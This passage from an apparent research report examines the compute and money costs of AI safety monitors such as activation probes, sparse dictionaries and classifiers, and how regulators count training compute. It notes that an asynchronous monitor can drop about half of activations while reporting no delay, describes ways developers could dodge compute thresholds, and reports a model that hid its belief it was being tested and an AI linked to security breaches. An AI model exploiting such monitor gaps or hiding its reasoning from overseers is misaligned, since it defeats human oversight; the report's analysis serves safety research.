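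Khatri tested both modes on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on a laptop processor. Eight small neural-network probes running inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time the model took to produce each token. The effect on overall speed was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Khatri makes no claim about GPUs, where the share could be much larger because the model runs faster. If a server produced a token every 10 milliseconds and the probes took as long as they did on the laptop, they would add 13% to the time per token.

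Khatri's more informative experiment used a deliberately slow asynchronous probe, which took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model needed per token. When the software waited for the probe, throughput fell by 53%. When it discarded activations that didn't fit in the queue, the model kept its normal speed, but about half of the activations never reached the probe. A developer could therefore report that a monitor adds no delay even though it skips about half the text.

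Serving engines such as the widely used, open-source vLLM process tokens from many conversations in a single batch, and the mix changes at every step, so Undercurrent has to keep matching each row of activations to its conversation. If the engine waits for an inline probe on one conversation, every other conversation in the batch waits too. Undercurrent also has to turn off CUDA graphs, a common optimisation that replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations, because the replay bypasses the code that captures activations. Khatri didn't measure the resulting slowdown.

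Changing the serving software can make a refresh necessary even if the protected model stays the same. For some models, vLLM adds up activations in a different place than the standard research software does. A simple hook would therefore read the wrong vector and give the probe meaningless input without raising an error. Undercurrent corrects for this, but its first release supports only vLLM 0.28.

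Spanioli and David (2026) used version 0.30 for their measurements in *GATEWATCH*. Each GateWatch monitor is a short logical rule over a few dictionary features, such as "A or B has appeared, and C has not". The software computes only the features the rules need, much like the 1,000-feature monitor in the earlier worked example, and is compatible with CUDA graphs. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 monitors of several kinds alongside Gemma 2 9B on one A100 GPU.

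| 1,000 monitors reading all 42 layers | Weights | Stored per conversation | Cache capacity kept | Throughput kept | Rise in slowest token times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, activations held until the end | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 76.5% | 85.1% | – |
| Linear probes, scores added layer by layer | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% | 8.4% |
| Small neural networks | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% | 23.7% |
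| Ordinary dictionary probes | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 72.2% | 66.1% | 95.5% |
| GateWatch rules | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% | 5.5% |

*All monitors combine information across tokens. Token times are the 99th percentile at eight requests a second.*

The cache is the memory where a server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. When monitors use some of that memory, the server can handle fewer conversations at once, or only shorter ones.

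The two rows for linear probes show that a FLOP count can greatly understate how much a method slows a server. Applying 1,000 of these probes to every token takes about $3\times10^8$ FLOPs, or 1.7% of a forward pass. Throughput fell by 14.9% when the server held the activations until the end of the pass, and by 4.2% when it added up the scores as each layer ran, although the probes compute the same scores either way. In a separate test, holding one set of activations from all 42 layers reduced throughput by 7.2% without any probes running. A developer who installed a single all-layer probe this way could therefore lose 7% of the server's capacity, even though the probe adds almost no FLOPs.

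GateWatch kept 97–98% of throughput in every configuration, but its advantage over well-implemented linear probes is small. When the monitors read only the last token of one layer, 1,000 linear probes kept 98.1–98.5% of throughput, slightly more than GateWatch's 97.6%. Linear probes were also more accurate on 24 classification tasks, where ordinary logistic regression on one layer averaged 83.8%, while the GateWatch rules averaged 80.5% with access to all the layers and 74.0% with only the same layer. The rules are easier to read, which may be a good reason to choose them, although Spanioli and David did not test whether people understand them better.

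GateWatch also needs dictionaries for every layer it reads, which Google had already trained for Gemma 2. If each of the 42 dictionaries used 4 billion tokens, the low end of Gemma Scope's range, training them took about $1.2\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, as much as the protected model uses to process 6.6 billion tokens. GateWatch saves 1.3% of throughput compared with linear probes that add up their scores layer by layer. If throughput is treated as a measure of compute, a developer who had to train the dictionaries would therefore need to process around 500 billion tokens to save as much compute as the training used.

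These measurements cover only serving overhead. Most of the 1,000 GateWatch rules were synthetic, and the monitors compared with GateWatch had random weights at all but one layer, though these take as long to run as trained weights. The results come from one GPU, one model and one serving engine. Monitoring a model split across many GPUs would require gathering activations from all of them, which could change the ranking.

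### Safety reasoning at OpenAI

OpenAI uses much more compute for some of its checks. Its Safety Reasoner is a language model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some recent launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of total compute.

OpenAI's 16% is a share of "total compute", whereas Anthropic's overheads are measured against the protected model's compute. OpenAI doesn't define the total or name the launches. If the total includes the safety reasoning itself, that reasoning uses 19% as much compute as everything else, which is the fairer number to compare with Anthropic's overheads, such as 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The 16% is a maximum, not an average. OpenAI says it often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute,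 then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

The Safety Reasoner takes more compute to run than a classifier but less to update, since OpenAI can revise a policy without retraining. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. To limit compute use, OpenAI runs small classifiers first to select the content that needs review in areas such as biology and self-harm. In some cases, the Safety Reasoner runs asynchronously so that users don't have to wait.

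### How far to trust a developer's own figures

Only the developer can measure some of these quantities. The share of traffic that a probe passes on depends on what real users send, which no public dataset reproduces. Anthropic's 5.5% is therefore better evidence of how much compute its system uses in deployment than any offline test, including Anthropic's own. Comparisons between successive systems at one company are also fairly reliable when the team counts compute the same way for each, as the consistent arithmetic behind Anthropic's table suggests it did.

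The paper describes 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused, while Anthropic's announcement calls those refused queries harmless. An outsider would need to read the flagged conversations to know whether they deserved refusal, and a sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many dangerous requests got through.

The figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic's 1% covers one group of dangers in text, while OpenAI's 16% may include image and video generation and many more policies. If Anthropic used the same design for ten unrelated topics, and each probe sent a different 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, the overhead for Opus 4 would be about 10%.

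## Rules for counting, and a full cost statement

Companies have no agreed rule for what to include in figures such as Anthropic's 1% or OpenAI's 16%. Regulators have had to decide which compute to count for a related purpose, because the EU and three US states have passed laws that place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train.

### Why regulators count training compute

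*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. It roughly predicts how capable a model will be. Developers can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It also rises with spending, so a threshold mainly affects the best-funded companies.

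The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOPs. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk, and the developer has to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois use $10^{26}$. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends using such thresholds only as a first filter, to find models that deserve closer examination.

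The number is a proxy for capability, so regulators can reasonably leave out compute that doesn't make the model more capable. Someone adopting a safety method needs a number that includes failed runs, because a failed run uses as much compute per hour as a successful one.

Compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI law. Developers now depend much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training, and current rules often don't count the compute these use.

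### What the existing rules include

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The brief recommends leaving out compute spent on discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly contain anything from them. It treats a chat model and a separately trained safety filter as two models in one system, each with its own compute total. It doesn't mention reward models or synthetic data.

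The European Commission (2025) gives more specific rules in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It tells developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. They can leave out the compute used to train reward models, value models and the teacher models used in distillation. They can also leave out testing, trial attacks and research that helps only through what people learn from it. The exceptions don't include running a reward model during training. The reward model's scores shape what the protected model learns, so the general rule seems to cover this compute.

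The compute used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out a synthetic-data experiment that fails and whose results it discards, so its total depends heavily on how it distinguishes rejected samples from failed experiments. Industry lobbyists had argued against counting synthetic data at all, saying that nobody can isolate the compute behind the portion that reaches the final training mix. The exception for public data apparently lets a developer lower its total by publishing data it generated for its own use.

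In the United States, California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the threshold definitions in all three states are materially identical. None of these definitions mentions the other items in the table.

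| Compute used for | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | The three US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model | Not mentioned | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Scoring answers during training | Not mentioned | Probably counted | Probably counted, as reinforcement learning |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counted unless public | Not mentioned |
| Discarded runs | Left out | Mostly left out | Not mentioned |
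| A separate safety classifier | Left out of the protected model's total | Not mentioned, probably left out | Not mentioned, probably left out |

*"Probably" marks a reading of the general rule where the text doesn't name the item.*

Under the state laws, a fine-tuned model's compute count includes the compute of the model it started from, so the count for a safety classifier fine-tuned from a very large model could exceed $10^{26}$. The laws probably still wouldn't cover the classifier, because they apply only to models designed for general output, and a classifier returns little more than a score.

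New York's law came closest to measuring what a model cost. The version signed in December 2025 applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million of compute, and to any model distilled from one of these. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped both the dollar threshold and the distillation clause. A small student model can now fall below the compute threshold however much compute its teacher needed. These gaps may not last, because California's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definitions.

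Erben and colleagues had proposed a stricter rule for reward models. They would count only the compute for running a reward model if it stays frozen while the protected model trains, but would count the training of both models if the two train each other. Meta repeatedly refitted its Llama 2 reward models, which looks more like the second case. The Commission's exception covers reward-model training in both cases.

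The amount of compute can be tiny. Erben and colleagues examined the preference training of Tülu 405B, a large model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model learned directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. This step took about $5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, compared with $4\times10^{25}$ for the rest of the training, yet it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They suggest letting developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asks for them.

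### The principles of Casper, Bailey and Schreier

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) knew of only one earlier public set of accounting guidelines, the Forum's, when they wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Five of their principles matter for auxiliary models. Developers should count everything upstream of the finished model, but leave out open resources that anyone can use for free. They should not have to count work done only to reduce risks to society. They may use estimates, and they should itemize their totals.

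Counting upstream compute would include the reward models and distillation teachers that the Commission leaves out. If upstream compute isn't counted, a developer can shift compute into a teacher, train a smaller student from it and report only the student's compute. Adopters also want to know the upstream compute, since they have to train or obtain the same teacher to repeat the method.

The exclusion of free resources would apply to a downloaded Gemma Scope dictionary. A threshold is meant to identify developers with unusual resources, and a file that everyone can download isn't unusual. The Commission has a narrower version of the rule for public synthetic data, which it says may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A cost comparison is different, because someone still used compute to train the free dictionary.

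Exempting work that only reduces risk is meant to keep a developer just below the threshold from skipping a safety measure that would push the total over. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety-oriented training. They argue that safety and capability are often hard to separate, that safety techniques can make a model more capable, and that exemptions would make the count less coherent.

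### One record, two totals

For auxiliary models of known size, the exemption would rarely change a legal outcome. The whole first Gemma Scope suite took about $6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, which is 0.06% of the American threshold and 0.6% of the European one. Counting every dictionary would matter only to a developer whose model was already that close to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the suite's compute would fall well within the permitted error.

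The same training can account for most of the compute an adopter uses. Training the transcoder in the earlier worked example takes about 0.0004% of $10^{26}$ FLOPs, which a regulator can safely ignore. But spread over a billion tokens of monitoring, that training adds the equivalent of 73 forward passes per token, so a paper that left it out would badly mislead an adopter.

The two purposes conflict only if the developer publishes a single total. With an itemised record, each reader can add up the lines that matter to them. For example, a record of the reward-model pipeline that Malik and colleagues used would list 120 candidate reward models, one pass of training for each, and one reinforcement-learning run with the selected model.

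| Item | GPU-hours spent | Counted towards the EU threshold | Repeated by someone following the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the chosen reward model | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Training the other 119 candidates | 7,616 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the value model during the run | 230 | 0 | 230 |
| Scoring answers with the reward model | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| The rest of the reinforcement-learning run | 461 | 461 | 461 |
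| Total | 8,448 | 538 | 832 |

*The run's 768 hours are divided according to the earlier FLOP estimate. The European column follows the Commission's list of exceptions.*

All three totals are correct. The developer spent 8,448 hours, a regulator in Brussels needs to know of 538 of them, and a team copying the recipe should plan for 832. If a paper reports only one of these totals, some readers will have a figure that is wrong for their purpose by a factor of ten or more.

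A record in GPU-hours leaves out the cost of human labels. In the earlier estimate, the labels cost $100,000 and the 832 GPU-hours cost about $2,080. The record therefore needs a column for money as well as one for compute.

### Testing the exemption on a reward model

A probe that only detects weapons requests has an obvious purpose, and so does a classifier that blocks them. A reward model's purpose is harder to identify because people prefer one answer to another for many reasons. Training a language model against the usual kind of reward model may make it more polite, more accurate and less willing to help with a crime in the same run.

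Under a strict reading, an exemption for work done *only* to reduce risk doesn't cover this kind of reward model, so all of its compute counts. A more generous rule would exempt part of the compute, perhaps in proportion to the share of comparisons that concern safety. But that share is a poor measure of what the protected model learns. A developer could also inflate it by adding cheap safety comparisons to a large helpfulness dataset, then claim a bigger exemption.

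Training a separate reward model for safety only partly separates safety compute from other compute. For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. About a tenth of the safety model's training mix was helpfulness data, which made it better at ranking two answers that were both safe. Meta then combined the two models' scores in the same reinforcement-learning runs. A regulator could perhaps exempt the training of the safety reward model, but there is no sensible way to divide the compute for those runs between safety and helpfulness.

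Exempting reward-model training would also remove very little of the disincentive, because training reward models on all of the Llama 2 comparisons took about 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain the largest model. A loose exemption could hide much more compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to training after pretraining, mainly to improve its reasoning. If a developer used $1.2\times10^{26}$ FLOPs in the same proportions and persuaded a regulator that the later training was for safety, its countable total would fall to $0.96\times10^{26}$, just below the American threshold.

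Most purely protective work doesn't need the exemption. The Forum's brief excludes a separate safety filter from the protected model's total because the filter is a separate model, whatever its purpose. The Commission's exceptions for testing and for auxiliary-model training don't depend on purpose either. The remaining work is mostly training that changes the protected model itself, where safety and usefulness are hardest to separate. A narrow exemption does little harm, but rules based on what the compute was used for are easier to check than rules based on why the developer used it.

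Researchers should report the same costs whether or not the law exempts a reward model, because anyone who adopts the reward model still has to pay for the labels, the training and the scoring.

### A one-page cost statement

The template below is original to this report, and no standards body has adopted it. It starts with the protected model, its version, and the baseline for any percentage. It then lists the build, running and refresh costs and who paid for each. It ends with the assumed volume, lifetime and number of refreshes, and the full cost per token at three volumes, calculated with the earlier formula $r + (B + nF)/T$.

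Every line needs a figure, a range or the words "not disclosed", because a blank would look like a zero. The statement should also mark outsiders' estimates so that readers don't mistake them for the developer's numbers.

For Anthropic's probe-first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the statement would look like this:

| Entry | Figure | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
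| Auxiliary models | A linear probe; a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 | |
| Baseline | Sonnet 4.5's own inference compute | |
| Data | Written by language models; amount not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Activation collection | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Training | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Discarded runs | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Testing | About 1,736 hours of human attacks, 198,000 queries; total payments not disclosed | Anthropic |
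| Staff time | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Serving | About 1% for Claude Opus 4; not disclosed for Sonnet 4.5, estimated at 0.8–5% | Anthropic |
| Memory and delay | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| One refresh | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Volume and lifetime | Not disclosed; 12 months assumed | |
| Number of refreshes | Not disclosed; none assumed | |
| Full cost at 10 million tokens | At least 40 | |
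| Full cost at 10 billion tokens | At least 0.05–0.09 | |
| Full cost at 1 trillion tokens | At least 0.008–0.05 | |

*Full costs are in forward passes of Sonnet 4.5 per token. They include serving and the 198,000 test queries, at an assumed 2,000 tokens each, and nothing else.*

Most of the build lines are empty, but the gaps matter less for Anthropic at high token volumes. At a trillion tokens and a running overhead of 1%, the undisclosed items would double the total only if they used as much compute as Sonnet 4.5 uses on 10 billion tokens. At ten trillion tokens, they would have to use ten times as much. Even a range from Anthropic spanning a factor of ten would probably settle whether these items make up a large share of the total.

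This matters more to a smaller company thinking of copying the design. If the company expects to process only 10 billion tokens, a build of that size would add the compute of a whole forward pass to every token, 100 times the 1% that Anthropic quotes. The company can't tell from the published figures whether a build that large is likely.

In the second case, an imagined group monitors Gemma 2 9B with a single dictionary from Gemma Scope. The group downloads the dictionary, tests it on its own messages and reads all the features on live traffic.

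| Entry | Figure | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Gemma 2 9B | |
| Auxiliary model | One dictionary with 131,000 features, reading one layer | |
| Baseline | Gemma 2 9B's own inference compute | |
| Data | 8 billion tokens of unlabelled text | Google |
| Activation collection | A pass shared with other dictionaries; about 100 tebibytes stored | Google |
| Training | $4.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs (estimate) | Google |
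| Discarded runs | Not disclosed | Google |
| Testing before release | Not disclosed | Google |
| Testing on the group's own messages | 10 million tokens (assumed) | The group |
| Staff time | Not disclosed by Google; the group should add its own | Both |
| Serving | 5.2% of a forward pass (estimate) | The group |
| Refreshes | None while the group keeps the same model | |
| Volume and lifetime | Total tokens as below, over 12 months (assumed) | |

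| Total volume | Compute the group pays for | Including Google's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 1.1 | 251 |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.053 | 0.30 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.052 | 0.055 |

*Forward passes of Gemma 2 9B per token. Google's shared activation pass is left out.*

The middle column is the right one for the group's own decision. It still includes build compute, because at 10 million tokens the group's own tests use about 20 times as much compute as running the dictionary.

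Researchers need the right-hand column if they are comparing dictionaries with probes or if their model has no published dictionaries. Naming who paid for training also helps prevent double counting, because every group's statement will list the same training run under Google.

The 251 forward passes are also less alarming when converted to dollars. At the assumed speed and rental price, training the dictionary costs about $63, plus about $200 if it needs its own activation pass. For a group with so little traffic, that may be a minor expense next to the time its staff spend finding useful features. This is another reason to report both units, since the ratio in forward passes compares a method with its alternatives and the dollar amount shows whether the difference matters.

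### Objections

Commercial secrecy is the most serious obstacle, because even a modest figure can reveal a model's design. A linear probe that reads all $L$ layers of width $d$ adds $Ld/N$ to the compute of a model with $N$ parameters. In a standard design $N$ is about $12Ld^2$, so

$$\frac{Ld}{N} \approx \frac{1}{12d}$$

A competitor could work out from an exact overhead of 0.001% that the model is about 8,300 entries wide, so Anthropic used illustrative overheads in its 2025 study.

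Reporting ranges removes most of the problem. If the developer rounds the overhead to the nearest power of ten, the same calculation gives a width between about 2,600 and 26,000, which is of little use to a competitor. The developer can also express the compute used for the build in tokens of ordinary traffic, which doesn't require disclosing the model's size.

Developers can also show exact figures to a few people instead of publishing them. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies could share the expected compute for a training run either publicly or only with trusted partners, such as their home governments. California law already partly supports this approach. It lets developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version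 for five years.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to undergo an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to the law firm Clark Hill. In a version from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors the unredacted documents but lets developers restrict note-taking and require that the documents be read on site. The audits check compliance with the safety law, which doesn't require developers to report how much compute a safeguard used. An auditor who already had access could confirm a cost statement with little extra work, but lawmakers or the developer would have to request that check.

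A second complaint is that keeping full accounts takes too much work. Small teams have little time for bookkeeping, and many abandon dozens of runs without recording any. But a useful statement can be very short. In two or three sentences, McKenzie and colleagues gave one figure for their whole project, $7,000, and explained what it included. Most papers give less information about the cost of building a monitor.

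The rules for legal thresholds offer other shortcuts. Developers in the EU may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and the Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. A cost statement could use the cut-off Erben and colleagues suggest and combine all the minor items, as long as together they make up less than a fifth of the total. The team should check this in money as well as in FLOPs, so that human labels aren't treated as minor just because they use few FLOPs.

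Critics could also fairly say that a table full of estimates gives a false impression of precision. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of training-compute estimates. In each pair, one estimate was based on hardware use and the other on the model's architecture, and the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Human time is even harder to measure, and people disagree about how to divide a shared research programme among its results.

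Developers should publish their estimate of build compute as a range, with the method behind it and no more digits than the evidence supports. Most decisions don't need a precise figure. For example, a developer choosing between a probe and a prompted model at a trillion tokens will usually make the same choice even if the build estimate is wrong by a factor of three. If developers publish no estimate, outsiders make their own guesses, and one such guess about Google's architecture search was 88 times too high.

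Voluntary statements may also make candid developers look worse than silent ones. A paper that reports 8,448 GPU-hours seems extravagant beside one that reports 64, even if the second omits the training of 119 models. Journals and conferences could reduce this penalty by asking everyone to report the same items. Until they do, readers should treat "not disclosed" as an unknown amount of compute, which could be larger than any figure the paper reports.

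## What developers adopt when they bear the cost

Developers pay for a safeguard whether or not they publish its cost, and they may reject it if it costs too much. Alignment researchers call the extra cost of a safer system over a less safe one the alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

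In 2017 Yudkowsky had described a similar burden in terms of time. The Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one careful and the other cutting every corner. Readers can vote on whether the careful project would take at least 50% longer, or at least two years longer if the faster project takes more than four years.

The alignment tax can in principle range from nothing to the whole value of the system, and at that upper limit no system can be both safe and useful. LessWrong's *alignment tax* gives Christiano's two responses, which are to make companies and governments willing to accept the tax, or to reduce it. Probes and cascades are attempts to reduce it.

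Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after ChatGPT's release. A performance tax is a drop in how well the model does its job, a development tax is the expense of aligning it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay to its release. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had similarly divided competitiveness into performance, cost and date.

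For an auxiliary model, the part of the tax that developers pay in compute or money is the full cost per token from the amortization formula, divided by $s$, the cost of serving a token without the safeguard:

$$\tau = \frac{r}{s} + \frac{B+nF}{sT}$$

The total running cost grows with traffic, while the build and refresh costs are fixed. Neither part includes delays or wrongly refused requests.

Leike converts lost performance into compute by asking how much extra inference would make up for it. Always sampling two answers and keeping the better one is a 100% tax. Leike counts sampling four answers on a tenth of tasks as a 40% tax, but counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%, unless the four come on top of an initial attempt.

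The tax can also be negative. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback and a reward model, cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many. This made the reward model easy to justify commercially, despite its high build cost. Leike also thought most of InstructGPT's development cost didn't depend on the model's size, so such costs should be a smaller share of the total for a more expensive model.

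### Safeguards on live services

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the clearest case of a developer describing compute overhead as a problem. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first system's overhead and refusal rate "limited the deployment viability" of the design, and they then built a system with 1% compute overhead, down from 23.7%. Leike had warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The first system exceeded that level, but the later one is well below it. However, Leike had moved to Anthropic by the time of the paper and is one of its authors, so his warning and the paper's statement aren't independent evidence.

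Anthropic first accepted higher compute use in a redesign meant to stop attacks that scattered a dangerous request through harmless text or disguised the answer. It later reduced compute, with a newer classifier model and better serving software alone cutting it about threefold.

It's also unclear how much of the problem was compute and how much was refusals. Cutting the overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves 22.7% of the compute for an average request. Cutting refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, the rates that Anthropic compares, prevents about one refusal in every 300 requests. The two improvements are worth the same if each wrongful refusal costs the company as much as serving 70 requests. If refusals really fell from 0.073% to 0.05%, as the production figures suggest, each one would have to cost as much as serving 1,000 requests. Outsiders don't know which estimate is closer, though Anthropic may.

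Kramár and colleagues explain that checking every request to Gemini with a comparably capable language model could double serving costs. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The compute needed to build the probe also affected its design. The team left long prompts out of the main training data because including them would have taken extra compute and infrastructure work, and looked for probe designs that could handle long prompts anyway. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to citing build compute as a reason for a decision, and the team still built a probe.

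Whether to have a safeguard at all seems to have depended more on risk than on cost. Kramár and colleagues quote Anthropic as explaining that it couldn't rule out needing stronger protection against people using its models to make weapons. Once a company reaches that conclusion, cost mainly affects which safeguard it chooses.

OpenAI's recent interest in interpretability also followed a safety problem. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The reported price of more than $5 billion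 is over 50,000 times the estimated compute cost of the first Gemma Scope, though presumably most of it would have paid for expertise and commercial prospects.

A few company accounts like these can't isolate the effect of cost on adoption. Overhead, refusals, resistance to attack and the perceived danger all changed together, and nobody observed a similar company that faced the same danger with a cheaper or more expensive safeguard. Companies also tend to write about the methods they adopted, so there may be no public record of methods they rejected as too expensive.

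### Why dictionaries stayed mostly in research

Anthropic and Google can both build dictionaries, but both chose probes for the live monitors described above. The stated reasons for doing less with dictionaries are mostly about usefulness.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where they could measure progress directly. The team had already reported that dictionaries did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent. Neel Nanda, who had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, described the change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested, in which a simple difference between activations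 proved useful. If a method that takes almost no compute to build works, even a modest amount of compute for a dictionary is hard to justify.

The change of direction didn't end Google's investment. The company released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, although it must have done most of the work earlier.

A year later, Anthropic's team described a comparable change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which is why researchers build dictionaries. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include investigating incidents and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning unwritten. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.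 Lindsey therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that read activations.

This looks like a shift of effort towards monitoring and away from complete decomposition, but the evidence is a statement of priorities, not spending figures, and Anthropic may still be spending heavily on dictionaries. Researchers in its fellows programme were still developing new ones in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

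Anthropic has adopted a method that takes far more compute to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team trained autoencoders for three Claude models, so it has spent the training compute more than once.

This overhead is more practical for an audit than for a live monitor because an audit covers far less text. Leike made the same argument about using AI for alignment research. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11% of the cost of developing the model.

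Researchers may also find that they don't need a dictionary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most neurons directly, without training a second model. In one image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, developers could avoid most of the compute needed to build a dictionary, but someone would still have to find the neurons that matter for a particular danger and test a monitor based on them.

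### Fixed costs and the size of the service

Suppose a developer's only alternative is to prompt a small language model at the ten cents per million tokens assumed earlier. The table shows three build costs spread over different amounts of traffic.

| What the developer builds | Build cost | $10^9$ tokens | $10^{12}$ tokens | $10^{15}$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder for the smallest Gemma 2 model, compute only | $525 | $0.53 | $0.0005 | $0.0000005 |
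| High-stakes probe, whole project's compute | $7,000 | $7 | $0.007 | $0.000007 |
| Probe with staff, labels and testing (assumed) | $500,000 | $500 | $0.50 | $0.0005 |

*Build cost per million tokens. The transcoder's cost assumes 210 H100-hours at $2.50.*

In the last row, the same probe takes a million times as much compute per token for the smallest service as for the largest. Google would process $10^{15}$ tokens in a little over three weeks at the volume it reported in October 2025. A service with a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would process $10^9$.

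The small service can still afford monitoring, since prompting a language model to read all of its traffic would cost $100. The same approach would cost the largest service $100 million, so spending $500,000 on a probe is clearly worth it if the probe is accurate enough. A high build cost therefore affects which kind of monitor a developer chooses more than whether it has one. Large companies also have far more reason to keep improving a probe, since they can spread the cost of repeated redesigns over more traffic.

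The small service is in a worse position if it needs something that a prompted model can't do by reading text, such as detecting reasoning that a model never writes down. It may then have to choose between a $500,000 build and no monitor, and compute is unlikely to be the main expense.

### What open releases change

An open release lets many small developers share one build. If a thousand services that each process $10^9$ tokens used the same $500,000 monitor, its build cost would fall from $500 to 50 cents per million tokens. In practice they pay nothing towards it, because the company that releases the monitor has already covered the cost, as Google did with Gemma Scope and Alibaba with Qwen-Scope.

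Anthropic has released trained natural language autoencoders for several open models, along with the training code. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, and they also released their code and fitted lenses. The new lens is still one linear map per layer, so developers can replace the old one without changing the rest of their software.

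Probes and dictionaries are useful only to people who can read the model's activations. A company that buys access to a commercial model normally receives only text, so it can't use them. It has to rely on the provider's safeguards or put its own classifier around the model.

Developers who run an open model still have to pay when they fine-tune it. Based on the earlier estimates, refitting one Gemma Scope dictionary for a fine-tuned model would cost about $3 to $26 in rented compute, including collecting new activations. Setting a new threshold would take 83 hours of checking messages, which would cost about $2,500 at an assumed $30 an hour. If the developer moves to a model with no published dictionary, training one of the same size costs about $260 in compute, plus the time of someone who knows how to do it.

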